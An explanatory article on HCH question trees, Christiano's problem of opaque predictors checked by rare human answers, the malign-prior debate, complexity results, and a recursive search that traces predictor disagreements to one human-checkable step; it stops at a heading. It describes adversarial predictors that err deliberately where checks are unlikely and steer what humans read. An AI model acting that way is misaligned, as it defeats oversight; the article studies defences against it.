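# Trees of human questions (HCH) and how disagreements between predictors reach the root question

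## Predicting a human's answers with predictors that cannot all be trusted

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. One family of alignment proposals makes a system useful by having it predict a person. When a user asks a question, a component called a *predictor* predicts how a particular human would answer, and the system outputs that prediction. If a question is too hard for one person to work out alone, the human can pass simpler questions to further copies of the same arrangement. This idealised structure is called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), and its questions and subquestions form a tree. The answer at the top depends on the answers below it, and in practice nearly all of those come from predictors.

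Some predictors may make mistakes, and others may deliberately give wrong answers to cause harm. It is hard to find the errors that matter while asking the actual human very few questions.

### Why imitate a person

The usual way to direct a machine is to write down an objective for it to pursue. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) illustrates why this is difficult with a research team that wants plans for finding a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve of a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but it would reject a plan to cover the landscape with robotic laboratories that run experiments quickly and wreck the biosphere. Naive attempts to write an objective that separates the two plans usually reward something nobody intended. A sensible person would not propose the robotic laboratories, so a machine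 that proposes what that person would propose gets some of their good sense without a written objective.

Paul Christiano argues in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that imitation is a dominant way of training machine learning systems, though few people describe it that way. His examples are object recognition systems, which copy human labellers, and translation systems, which copy human translators.

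The main alternative is to let the machine propose answers and have a person score them. According to *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, scoring suits weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the scorer, and imitation suits very powerful ones, which can copy a person well. Christiano explains why in *Automated assistants*. A strong system searching for a high score may find an answer that people rate highly for bad reasons, or one that interferes with their ability to rate it. A weak imitator cannot tell what the person will do, and its best guess may be a poor answer. Most real systems will be strong in some respects and weak in others, and Christiano wrote that he did not know how to get the benefits of both methods.

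Cohen and Hutter make the boldest claim for imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who had such control would accept human extinction. A machine that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely bad imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. This is a good argument against the idea that imitation as such leads to catastrophe, but it applies much less to a machine that imitates well on almost every question and badly on a handful. Christiano points out in *Against mimicry* that what happens in that case depends on how the system approximates an objective that it cannot meet exactly. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk for a general audience from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,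 lists the difficulty of imitating human behaviour among six potential problems with highly capable systems.

Imitating one person also has limits. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) note that human demonstrations and judgements stop working as a training signal when a task is too complicated for a human to evaluate directly. They propose combining solutions to easier subproblems, as a tree of questions does.

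### One human answer for 100,000 questions

A predictor is needed because there are far more questions than a person has time to answer. *Automated assistants* describes a design in which the user personally carries out about one command in a hundred, to supply training data, while the assistant may make thousands, millions or even billions of small decisions on its own. The right decision in each case is whatever the user would have recommended, but the user is almost never asked.

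*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a natural safeguard in which the human labels a small random subset of cases, chosen only after the system has acted on them. As long as the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, those cases do not differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on them must also behave well on the others. This deals with many ordinary failures, such as out-of-date training data, but it limits only how often the system errs. A predictor that errs on one question in 100,000 has a 99% chance of passing a thousand random checks in a row.

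Whether such a rare error matters depends on the stakes. Taylor and colleagues want guarantees that a system will make no significant mistakes after a certain period, because one small mistake can be catastrophic in a safety-critical setting. Christiano distinguished two ways prediction errors could cause serious trouble. A system might keep making bad predictions in situations that people rarely or never explore, so the errors go uncorrected. Or a few bad predictions might be disastrous before anyone could react. He thought the uncorrected errors were the more fundamental problem, and he posed an open problem about them.

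*Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* describes a system that answers N = 100,000 questions each day by predicting a human's responses. The human has time to answer exactly one of them. A day goes badly if even one prediction is not acceptably good, and goes well otherwise. The task is to choose which questions the human answers to minimize the number of bad days.

Two assumptions describe how good the predictor is. Both use *log loss*, a penalty equal to the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. The loss is one bit if the predictor gave the human's actual answer a probability of 1/2, and three bits if it gave that answer a probability of 1/8.

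- Some good-enough predictor exists, whose predictions are always acceptable. Any predictor whose expected log loss on a given day comes within one bit of the good-enough one's also makes acceptable predictions that day.
- Over any sequence of data points, the predictor in use loses at most R = 10 bits more in total than the good-enough one.

The ten-bit limit on total extra loss covers only the data points that the predictor receives, and it receives one human answer a day. If the human answered every question, each bad day would add at least one bit of expected extra loss, so there would be only about ten bad days. But with one answer a day, the other 99,999 predictions are never checked against a correct answer, and errors among them add nothing to the loss. Suppose that the predictor errs on one question each day and the human answers a question picked at random. It would then take 100,000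 days on average, or about 274 years, for the human to answer a question that the predictor got wrong, and every day of the wait would be a bad one.

Christiano also assumes that each day's questions come from the same unchanging distribution, which removes one common source of failure. A solution may assume that the good-enough predictor can forecast which questions the actual predictor will answer poorly, and that it can make predictions spanning many days. It may also change the prediction procedure, if the change is feasible, and invent questions for the human that no user asked. It may not rely on seeing the predictor's inner workings (hence "opaque" in the title), and it must work even when the predictor's errors are adversarial. Ideally, the number of bad days would have a limit that does not grow with N. Christiano knew of no earlier work that addressed the problem directly, and he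 said it might be impossible to solve.

### Errors on purpose

An *adversarial predictor* may err on purpose, choosing questions where a wrong answer does the most damage and is least likely to be checked. Such errors can be much more harmful than accidental ones, which fall more or less at random and many of which do no harm.

A prediction algorithm trained only to predict well can still contain a predictor that cannot be trusted. Christiano's example is a predictor that is uncertain about where its data come from. It gives a probability of 50% to the intended model, in which the human and the surrounding world are what they appear to be, and 50% to the hypothesis that its observations come from a simulation that somebody controls. The controller can make the simulated human answer as the real one would in almost every case, but differently in a very small number of strategically chosen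 situations. In those situations, a system that samples its answers from this predictor would give the controller's answer about half the time.

The odds between the two hypotheses stay even, however many answers the human supplies, as long as both give each answer the same probability. Suppose the human then answers one of the chosen questions, and the intended model gave the actual answer a probability of 0.9 while the simulation hypothesis gave it 0.01. The odds jump to 90 to 1, and the simulation hypothesis keeps about 1% of the weight. The predictor has lost just under one bit relative to the intended model, well within its allowance of ten. One well-placed question would therefore nearly eliminate the hostile hypothesis, but the hypothesis loses no weight until somebody asks that question.

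The worry that some predictors cannot be trusted is clearest for *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter programs. No physical computer can run it, but Christiano suggests it as a first model of a very powerful predictor. According to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, many of these programs will contain agents with preferences, who have an incentive to alter their simulations to change the predictions. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano conceded that his original account had been unclear and retold it as a story about a civilisation that comes to believe it lives inside such a calculation, though he did not claim that the story was especially realistic.

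Cohen and Hutter reject the argument on grounds of simplicity. They argue that the hostile hypothesis amounts to the claim that intelligent beings pick important and exploitable worlds at random, broadcast observations from them, and happened to pick this human on this planet. Removing the beings leaves a shorter hypothesis, that the data come from some important and exploitable world, which happens to be this one. A predictor that gives more weight to shorter explanations should therefore favor the hypothesis without the beings. Cohen and Hutter also maintain that including the beings doesn't shorten the description of where in the universe the observations come from, since the beings have to specify that location too.

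On this last point, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* partly agrees with Christiano. Solomonoff induction does not assume that its observations reach a predictor inside the world; they might come from the middle of a star. The author, previously a sceptic, already knew this but came to think that it gives Christiano's argument some support. Beings who want to influence decisions would look only at places where somebody makes decisions, so their hypothesis can leave out most of the information needed to specify the location. The author still guesses that the threat is not real in practice, because the hostile universe would have to be simple but produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and its inhabitants would need large amounts of computation and a strong wish to influence other universes.

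The dispute is about how much weight an idealised predictor would give to one strange hypothesis, and neither side has a proof. Christiano's condition does not depend on which side is right. Even an ideal predictor makes errors, because past observations do not always determine the next one, and he thought worst-case guarantees were worth having even setting the simulation aside. A method that can handle errors chosen by an adversary can also handle random errors.

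### Asking where the predictors differ

Taylor and colleagues retell a parable that involves no adversary. The US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. All the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy one, and the network has learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The hypothesis about tanks and the hypothesis about brightness fit the training data equally well, and more pictures of the same sort would never show which one the network had learned.

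*Active learning* means choosing which questions to ask the human so that the system learns as much as possible from few answers. In its basic form, the learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far, finds a case where those hypotheses give different answers, asks the human about it, and drops the hypotheses that were wrong. In the tank example, the learner picks a picture of an American tank in sunshine and drops the brightness hypothesis once the human labels the tank American.

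The same procedure applies to predictors of a human. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* simplifies Christiano's problem to n predictors, of which one is good and the others may be arbitrarily evil, without knowing in advance which is the good one. When they all agree on a question, their answer is safe to use because the good predictor also gave it. When they disagree, the human's answer contradicts at least one of them. In the simulation example, a single question on which the predictors disagree replaces the wait of centuries, provided that somebody can find such a question.

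With an opaque predictor, it is hard to find questions whose answers would teach the system something, because there is no list of hypotheses to compare, only the predictor's overall output. One could ask the predictor which questions it will answer badly, but a poor score does not show that there is anything to learn. If the question asks the human to name a digit at random, even the best possible predictor has a loss of more than three bits, and the answer teaches the system nothing. The system would need to estimate how much greater the actual predictor's loss is than that of the good-enough one, and Christiano saw no clear way to use the predictor to do this.

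Active learning also gives a hostile predictor a new kind of influence. If the system asks the human the questions on which predictors disagree, a predictor can influence what the human reads by choosing where to disagree. One risk identified in the scheme for mixed predictors is "weird" questions that cause bad results when the human sees them. The predictor that provoked such a question may be trusted less afterwards, but by then the human has read it. *Reliable prediction* notes that even without a hostile predictor, a learner that seeks the most ambiguous questions can end up with strange ones instead of informative ones. The same page describes a partial remedy: asking only questions drawn from a realistic model of what people ask. It also describes KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the learner takes questions as they come and either predicts accurately or signals that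 it cannot.

So far the questions have formed a plain list, and the system answers all of them in a day. A system built from subquestions depends on far more answers than it ever looks up. Christiano's version has a separate prediction problem for every string of up to 100 binary digits, more than 10^30 in all. If the predictor would answer any one of them badly, that can spoil the day even if the question never comes up.

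Three questions follow. What counts as the system's answer in a tree where a human answers some questions directly and passes others on? When two predictors give different answers to the *root question*, the one the user asked, where in the tree does their disagreement begin, and can anyone find that point without searching the whole tree? Which questions in the tree may anyone ask a real human to find out which predictor is right?

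## How a tree of questions fixes what the system says

HCH starts with a person called Hugh, who has a machine that answers questions. As Christiano defines it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), the machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The copies differ only in the question they are given. Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought it had plenty of problems.

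The definition is a recursion. Write H for the human's *step*, which is whatever the human does at one node: answer directly, or ask further questions and combine the answers. If the human who receives question Q asks the subquestions Q1 to Qk, then

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH(Q1), …, HCH(Qk)).

The idea is easiest to see with a person who always answers the same question in the same way. If the human asks no further questions, HCH(Q) is the human's direct answer to Q. The human may choose Q2 after reading the answer to Q1, so the answers can affect which questions belong to the tree. Real people's answers vary from one occasion to the next, so for them H gives a probability for each possible answer.

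### Counting the primes below 32

Suppose the root question is how many prime numbers there are below 32. Each number from 0 to 31 has a five-digit binary form, from 00000 to 11111. The human splits the question by the first digit, asking one copy how many of the primes start with 0 and another how many start with 1. Those copies split their questions by the second digit, and the next copies split theirs by the third. Only four numbers share a three-digit prefix, so a copy who receives one answers directly. For example, prefix 100 covers 16, 17, 18 and 19, two of which are prime, so the copy answers 2.

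| Digits fixed | Number of primes with each prefix |
|---|---|
| None (root) | 11 |
| One | 0: 6; 1: 5 |
| Two | 00: 4; 01: 2; 10: 3; 11: 2 |
| Three | 000: 2; 001: 2; 010: 1; 011: 1; 100: 2; 101: 1; 110: 0; 111: 2 |

The tree has 15 nodes. A person checks four numbers at each of eight nodes and adds two counts at each of the other seven. The person at the root only adds 6 and 5.

HCH's answer is whatever these steps produce, whether or not it is correct. If the human mistakenly believes that 1 is prime, prefix 000 gets the answer 3 and the root gets 12, so a perfect predictor of HCH would output 12.

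Some theoretical work on question trees builds correctness into its definitions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines a *one-step aggregator* for yes-or-no problems, a simple algorithm that takes a problem, a list of subproblems and a proposed answer to each. It must return the correct answer to the problem whenever all the proposed answers are correct, though it may reject a way of splitting the problem that is hard to verify. The paper treats human judgement separately, as a black box that answers yes or no to any question. Adding two counts of primes gives the correct total whenever both counts are correct, but a person's step in HCH has no such guarantee.

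### Predicting HCH and building HCH from a predictor

Nobody can run HCH, since it needs unlimited copies of a person, so Christiano defines versions that somebody could build. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. He stresses that HCHᴾ is totally different from P's prediction of HCH.

The difference matters as soon as P makes a mistake. Suppose P gives a count of one prime with prefix 110, when there are none. A predictor of HCH should still answer 2 for prefix 11, because real copies of the human would have counted correctly. A predictor of HCHᴾ should instead predict what a human would say after asking P. That human receives the answers 1 and 2 for prefixes 110 and 111 and replies 3, so 3 is the accurate prediction for prefix 11. In the same way, the accurate prediction becomes 6 for prefix 1 and 12 for the root. The root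 answer is wrong, even though P made only one mistake and its other three predictions were accurate.

Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general than a direct prediction of HCH, but to be easier to implement, partly because it can have training data. A real person can answer a question with the current machine's help, but nobody can produce a sample of HCH's answer to a hard question. In a comment under the post, Rafael Harth describes HCHᴾ as the limit of a series of training rounds. P first learns to predict the unaided human, and each later round builds on the previous round's predictor. On the prime tree, a successful first round would get the three-digit prefixes right, and getting the root right would take four rounds.

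HCHᴾ cannot be more capable than P, because P produces all of its answers. Christiano did not know whether it would be as capable as P, but he suspected it would not be. He was more optimistic about max-HCH, which replaces the predictor with a reinforcement learning system that looks for the answer a human would rate most highly after consulting the same system. He saw a tension between capability and safety in all these versions, because a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests.

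### An error at a question nobody asks

Christiano's tree of binary strings is a much larger version of the same count. The user asks how many 100-bit primes there are, and the question for each string is how many of those primes start with it. To answer, the human can ask about the same string with a 0 appended and with a 1 appended. At a billion answers per second, getting through the tree would take about 80 trillion years. In practice the system skips nearly all of the questions by predicting what the human at the root would say after consulting the machine.

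Suppose the predictor would give an unreasonably large number for the primes that start with 100100, and can predict that it would do so. It then predicts that a human counting the primes that start with 10010 would receive this number and add it in, that the human one level higher would receive the inflated total, and so on up to the root. The root answer is then wrong even though nobody has ever asked the system about 100100. A predictor that could not foresee its own bad answer would not carry the error upwards in this way.

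Christiano thought the tree version of his problem was harder to formalize than the version with a plain list of questions, and much harder to solve. He wrote that if the tree version turned out to be impossible, that would be a real challenge to building systems this way.

### When more than one set of answers fits

In the prime tree, the answers for the three-digit prefixes depend on no other answers. They determine the answers for the two-digit prefixes, which determine those for the one-digit prefixes, and so on up to the root. The same reasoning applies to any question whose chains of subquestions all eventually end. Such a question is called *well-founded*, and it has exactly one HCH answer once the human's step is fixed.

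A circular question may have many consistent answers. If Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged, the recursion reduces to HCH(Q) = HCH(Q), which any answer satisfies. A circular question may also have no fixed answer. If Hugh always gives the opposite of the machine's answer to the same question, neither yes nor no is consistent, but answering yes exactly half the time would be.

Richard Kennaway, a commenter under Christiano's post, asked how the recursion could ever stop, given that all the copies are identical. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, so does the simulated one. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that the questions can differ even if the people don't. Hugh can answer the questions he is able to and split those that are too complicated. He can also attach a note of how many times the question has been split, or the whole chain of questions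 so far, so that a copy can notice when the chain is going in a circle. Kennaway concluded that Hugh must only ask the machine questions that are "smaller" than the one he was asked, in some well-ordered sense.

A commenter called cousin_it described a more worrying way for the recursion to have several solutions. There might be a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving that same text as their answer. If the machine returns this text to every question, and Hugh always consults the machine before he answers, then Hugh will read the text and repeat it, and the machine will have imitated him perfectly. Sensible answers might satisfy the recursion too, but the definition doesn't favor them.

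The universal answer is not a solution for the prime tree, because the people with three-digit prefixes don't ask the machine anything. It could become one if they asked the machine to double-check their counts and each copy doing the checking asked for another check, without end. Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions when the questions are not well-founded. If one of those solutions is bad, he wrote, somebody has to rule it out, and he would not count on a method "magically finding the answer". Well-foundedness protects only the ideal HCH. A hostile predictor could still output a harmful text at any node. Whether some questions are unsafe to put to a person is a separate problem.

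Computer scientists have a standard way to pick a single solution, which is to start with no answers and fill in each one only when every answer it depends on is available. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) applies this method to language models that call themselves. Circular questions stay undefined. If Hugh always consults the machine first, the universal answer never appears, because no copy could give it before another copy had. But a trained predictor outputs something for every question, including the circular ones, so this method does not determine what it will output.

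### Ten levels, ten questions and one day

A limit on the number of levels also removes the circles. Ought, a research organization that studied how to split hard questions into easier ones, instead limits the total number of questions. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, f(x, n) stands for the solution to a task x with at most n calls to a human worker who has 15 minutes. HCH is the limiting case with no bound on n. Each worker has a budget of calls and decides how many each subquestion may use. Any unused calls come back with the answer.

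If a worker's 15 minutes keep running while they wait for answers to subquestions, the whole tree has to finish within the 15 minutes of the person at the top. If the clock stops, a real person can keep thinking without using up any of their time. Ought prefers to stop the clock and, each time an answer comes back, give the task to a new worker who has only the written notes. This loses any thoughts the previous worker did not write down, but it also makes each step depend only on text, which a predictor can read as well as a person can.

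In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it asked for the hardest problem a tree could solve with ten levels if each person had one day and ten questions. The top level has one person, the next has ten, and the bottom has a billion. The total is 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about three million years of work. Nine out of ten of these people are at the bottom and have nobody to ask. If one answer in 100,000 were wrong, the tree would contain about 11,000 wrong answers.

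Christiano guessed that such a tree was "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass each other pointers to longer texts. He added that this depended on the human and was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic. In reply, cousin_it said that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. He asked Christiano to describe how people at different levels of the tree would spend their day, and the exchange ends there.

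This is a serious objection, because nobody in the tree has time to become a physicist. For the tree to work out general relativity, understanding has to build up in the written questions and answers, in pieces that a newcomer can absorb and improve within a day. Kennaway had a different doubt, that at best the tree would give the same answer Hugh would have reached alone, only faster. That would still be valuable if Hugh would have needed three million years, but it assumes that a crowd of people with a day each can match one person who remembers everything. Only experiments can show how well people divide up hard problems like this.

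### Passing on more than a person can read

The pointers in Christiano's guess distinguish two versions of HCH. In *weak HCH*, people exchange only ordinary text, and only with the people directly above or below them in the tree. Each message must be short enough for one person to read or write. Ought points out that people in weak HCH could not even sort a list of a million items, because the list would be too long to give to the first person.

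In *strong HCH*, messages can contain *pointers*, short labels for texts of any length. Those texts may contain further pointers. A person can open a pointer to see what it stands for, or pass it on unopened. To summarize a book, for example, someone could read the first few sentences and give another person a pointer to the rest. Pointers can also refer to earlier conversations, so a person can ask a follow-up question to a copy who has already answered one. Weak HCH is enough for the prime tree, where every message is a few digits long.

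### What an ideal tree could compute

Evan Hubinger compared weak and strong HCH with tools from complexity theory in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), following earlier work on AI debate by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues. A *complexity class* is a set of problems that a computer can solve with certain resources. Four classes of yes-or-no problems matter here, and each contains all the ones before it:

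- P: problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.
- PSPACE: problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.
- EXP: problems that a computer can solve in an exponential number of steps, such as 2^n for an input of length n.
- R: problems that some program always solves in the end, with no limit on time or memory.

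Hubinger models the human as able to solve any problem in P but nothing harder. The predictor is optimal, so it imitates the human perfectly, and the human can consult it. A proposal *accesses* a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has some polynomial-time strategy that makes every optimal predictor answer correctly. The human need not be able to verify the answer. The results are all lower bounds, so a proposal could be stronger than its listed class. An optimal imitation of a human who works alone can solve only problems in P.

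The proofs show how a tree of people could run a *Turing machine*, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a long tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head over one of the cells. At each step, a fixed table of rules determines what the machine writes in that cell, which way the head moves, and which of a few internal states the machine enters next.

Hubinger first proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. In this proof, each question contains a Turing machine's state and the contents of its tape. The human carries out one step of the computation and asks a copy what the machine will output from there. Each copy does the same until one receives a question in which the machine has halted, and that copy returns the machine's output. Each person asks at most one question, so the tree is a single chain. Since each question must include the whole tape, the proof only covers machines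 whose tape stays polynomially long.

In the proof for EXP, each question asks about a single detail, such as which symbol is in cell 7 after step 1,000, so the human never has to copy the tape. The human first asks where the head was after step 999. If the head was not at cell 7, the symbol there did not change, so the human asks what that symbol was after step 999. If the head was at cell 7, the human asks for the machine's state and the symbol there after step 999, then looks up in the table what the machine wrote. The human can answer questions about step 0 without help, because the answers are in the original input. Every chain of questions ends at step 0, so the recursion has only one solution.

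A tape with 2^100 cells is too long to write out, but the number of any step or cell in a run of that length has only about 100 binary digits, so the questions stay short even when the run is exponentially long. Hubinger first made this argument for another proposal, market making, and was not sure it would apply to weak HCH. He later showed that it does, and added a note to the first post saying its list was out of date. The PSPACE proof was still correct as a lower bound, but the new proof raised that bound.

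Yang and colleagues use much the same construction for their models and also prove a matching upper limit. If no call holds more than L symbols, the number of different questions is at most exponential in L, and a computer can fill in a table of all the answers in exponential time. The same reasoning applies to weak HCH with a polynomial-time human, so weak HCH can solve exactly the problems in EXP.

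Strong HCH can go further because nobody has to read or number the whole tape. In Hubinger's proof, each question contains the machine's state and pointers to the tape on either side of the head. The human opens only what is needed for one step, changes one cell and passes the pointers on. This works for any Turing machine that eventually stops, however much tape it uses, so strong HCH accesses R. Ought uses the same linked tape to argue that recursion with pointers can carry out any computation.

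The results depend on extremely deep trees. In the EXP proof, a question about one step leads to questions about the step before, so a run of 2^100 steps needs a tree about 2^100 levels deep. A tree of polynomial-time humans with only ten levels contains polynomially many people. An ordinary program could simulate them all in polynomial time, so the tree can solve only problems in P. The EXP result therefore doesn't support Christiano's guess about general relativity.

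A commenter under Hubinger's post doubted that the results apply to any real system. If no physical machine can solve problems outside P, nobody can build the optimal predictors that the proofs assume, and safety arguments that rely on those predictors do not cover the systems people build. Another commenter thought the complexity classes were only meant as an analogy. A person can solve a small puzzle from a class that is hard in general, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P. This commenter still found it useful to know what would happen with optimal predictors, just as proving that a learning algorithm works under ideal conditions gives some reason to trust it.

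The proofs show that a tree can in principle solve very hard problems using only short questions and simple steps. They don't establish how well the tree tolerates errors, and the EXP construction tolerates them badly. Every answer about one step of the run depends on answers about the step before, so one wrong answer near the start can change the verdict at the root.

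## The recursive search for the node where two predictors part

One wrong answer deep in a question tree can change the answer at the root, and the tree may have far too many nodes to check. Christiano raised this problem in a comment under *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, which proposed asking the human a question only when predictors with good records disagree on the answer. He was not sure this would be enough, because the systems he had in mind depend implicitly on their answers to a very large number of questions.

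The scheme's author replied with a short recursive algorithm. If two predictors give different answers to the root question, they must also differ about something further down the tree. The algorithm follows the difference from question to subquestion until it reaches a single step that a human can check. Christiano agreed and withdrew his complaint. He wrote that the tree made the problem more subtle but did not rule out the approach.

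The author later added a note that active learning would work fine after all for the plain list of 100,000 daily questions in Christiano's original problem. The author had been imagining a vastly larger number when criticising active learning for failing to cope. A computer can compare two predictors on all 100,000 questions, so the list needs no recursive search, unlike a tree of 10^30 questions.

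### Two questions at a time

The reply also suggested a format for the tree that makes the search simpler. A human who receives a question X either answers it or returns a pair of questions, Y and Z. A second copy answers Y. A third copy receives Z with the answer to Y attached, and its answer to that becomes the answer to X. If + stands for attaching one text to another, then

HCH(X) = HCH(Z + HCH(Y)).

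On the prime tree, the person at the root returns "How many of the primes below 32 start with 0?" as Y and "How many primes are there below 32, given this many that start with 0?" as Z. The answer to Y is 6. The next copy of the person receives Z with the 6 attached. To get the rest of the count, this copy returns "How many of them start with 1?" as a new Y and "Add this number to 6" as a new Z. The answer to the new Y is 5, and a last copy adds 5 to 6 and replies 11.

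Each split now takes three nodes: one to start the count, one to continue it and one to add. The tree grows from 15 nodes to 29, but no one's task is harder. A human can ask five subquestions in the same way, by putting whatever the next person needs to know into Z.

The advantage is that the human's step at X depends only on the text of X, so a person can check the step by reading that one question. Nobody has to come back to a question later and combine the answers.

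### Following the difference down

Call the two predictors A and B. For any question, each can predict the *answer*, which is what the whole tree below that question would produce, and the human's step, which is now either a direct answer or a particular pair Y and Z. The search begins when A and B predict different answers to the root question.

```
search(X):        (A and B give different answers to X)

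    if A and B predict different steps at X:
        stop, and ask the human to carry out the step at X

    if both predict the same direct answer to X:
        stop: at least one predictor has contradicted itself

    otherwise both predict the same pair (Y, Z):
        if A and B give different answers to Y:
            search(Y)
        else, with y as their shared answer to Y:
            if A and B give different answers to Z + y:
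                search(Z + y)
            else:
                stop: at least one predictor has contradicted itself
```

The search settles Y before it moves on to Z. Suppose that A answers 3 to Y and B answers 6. The two predictors would then have the next person receiving different questions, and any difference between their final answers might come entirely from the 3 and the 6. The search therefore moves on to Z only when both predictors would attach the same answer to Y, so that both are predicting the response to the same text.

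### Why the search must end

Suppose the tree is finite and each prediction is a single text rather than a probability distribution. The search then always ends at a question where A and B predict different steps, or where at least one of them has made inconsistent predictions.

To prove this, we first show that A and B give different answers to every question the search visits. Their answers to the root question differ by assumption, and the search moves to a new question only after finding that their answers to it differ. Let X be any visited question.

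- If A and B predict different steps, the search stops and a human can check the step.
- If both predict that the human would directly answer a, then the tree's answer to X is a. But A and B gave different answers to X, so at least one of them gave something other than a, which contradicts its own prediction of the step.
- If both predict the same pair and give different answers to Y, the search moves down to Y.
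- If both predict the same pair and the same answer y, but give different answers to Z + y, the search moves down to Z + y.
- If both also give the same answer to Z + y, that answer must be the answer to X. At least one of the predictors gave a different answer to X, and so contradicted itself.

Every move goes down one level. A finite tree has a lowest level, so the search cannot go on forever.

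The search follows steps that both predictors expect, which might not be the steps a real person would take. If one predictor is good (here, meaning that all its predictions are correct), then any step or answer that both predict is correct, and the search never leaves the real tree. Two bad predictors, however, could agree on an endless series of subquestions that no human would ask. To keep the search finite, each question includes a counter showing how many levels are left. The counter falls by one at each level, and at zero the only permitted step is a direct answer. In *Argument, intuition, and recursion*, Christiano proposes a similar counter to deal with circular arguments.

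The search can end in two ways, neither of which rules out a good predictor. If it ends at a step, the human's response can match at most one of the two predictions, so it refutes at least one predictor. If it ends at a contradiction, comparing each predictor's answers with its own other predictions shows which predictor is at fault, without the human's input.

A hostile predictor gains nothing by changing its behaviour once the search has started, because the search records every answer. If B gives a wrong answer at the root and then agrees with A about everything below, B's root answer contradicts its other answers.

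A predictor that survives one search may still be wrong at nodes the search never visited. But suppose there are n predictors, one of which is good. Each search removes at least one bad predictor, so after at most n − 1 searches the remaining predictors, including the good one, all agree on the root answer. This limit applies to the total number of searches across all root questions, because refuted predictors are removed permanently.

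### A wrong count at prefix 101

Suppose that A is a good predictor on the prime tree, and that B makes one mistake. The numbers with prefix 101 are 20, 21, 22 and 23, of which only 23 is prime, but B predicts that the human would count 4. B carries the mistake upwards consistently, giving 6 instead of 3 for prefix 10, 8 instead of 5 for prefix 1, and 14 instead of 11 at the root.

| Question | A's answer | B's answer | What the search finds next |
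|---|---|---|---|
| How many primes are below 32? | 11 | 14 | Same step; both give 6 for prefix 0 |
| The same, given 6 with prefix 0 | 11 | 14 | Same step; 5 against 8 for prefix 1 |
| How many have prefix 1? | 5 | 8 | Same step; 3 against 6 for prefix 10 |
| How many have prefix 10? | 3 | 6 | Same step; both give 2 for prefix 100 |
| The same, given 2 with prefix 100 | 3 | 6 | Same step; 1 against 4 for prefix 101 |
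| How many have prefix 101? | 1 | 4 | Different steps: "1" against "4" |

The human now receives one question, about how many of the numbers from 20 to 23 are prime. The human answers 1, which refutes B. The human doesn't need to know about the other numbers below 32 or that two predictors disagreed.

B's error could instead have been in the addition. Suppose B gives the correct count of 1 for prefix 101 but still gives 6 for prefix 10. The search then reaches the question where the human has to add 1 and 2. If B answers 3, it contradicts its earlier answer of 6. If B predicts that the human would say 6, the human does the sum and gets 3, which shows that the prediction is wrong.

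### The cost grows with depth

In this run, the search visited six of the 29 nodes and made 14 comparisons, including the one at the root that started it. The saving is modest here but grows quickly with the size of the tree. At each node the search makes at most three comparisons, one each for the steps, the answers to Y and the answers to Z + y. Searching a tree with d levels therefore takes at most 3d + 1 comparisons, though the tree may have as many as 2^d − 1 nodes.

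Christiano's tree for 100-bit primes has 10^30 strings, but the search in the two-question format needs only about 500 comparisons to trace a disagreement at the root to its source. The human still answers at most one question.

The saving depends on the tree being much wider than it is deep. The tree in Hubinger's PSPACE proof is a single chain. If the computation takes a million steps, the chain has about a million levels, and the search may have to go through them one by one.

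### What the search takes for granted

The reply that proposed the search states two conditions. First, the disagreement must reach the root, because the search starts only when the predictors give different root answers. The search will therefore miss errors that cancel on the way up, and may miss differences spread over so many nodes that none stands out. Second, every question in the tree, or in a sample of it, must be safe to ask the human. The human reads at most one, but a hostile predictor can influence which one, so it isn't enough for most to be safe.

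Christiano also wanted to be able to invent potentially troublesome questions before a user asked one. The scheme for mixed predictors cannot quite do this, because it handles questions only as they arrive. He suggested forcing the invented questions to closely resemble the ones that would actually come up, but he thought the situation was tricky and subtle.

The proof also needs exact predictions. The counts in the prime tree are easy to compare, but two correct answers in ordinary prose may share few words, and somebody has to decide whether they differ in substance. If the predictors give probabilities, there may be many possible answers to Y, each leading to a different next question.

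A more serious difficulty is that the proof assumes the good predictor never contradicts itself. Christiano's open problem assumed only that the predictor is good enough, and such a predictor might answer the root question without having worked through the tree. It might correctly predict 11 at the root, while its predictions for the two halves add up to 12 because it is slightly wrong about one of them. The search would treat this as a contradiction and remove the predictor, even though its root answer was right. When a real predictor contradicts itself, it is probably better to train it more than to remove it.

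### The same search between untrusted computers

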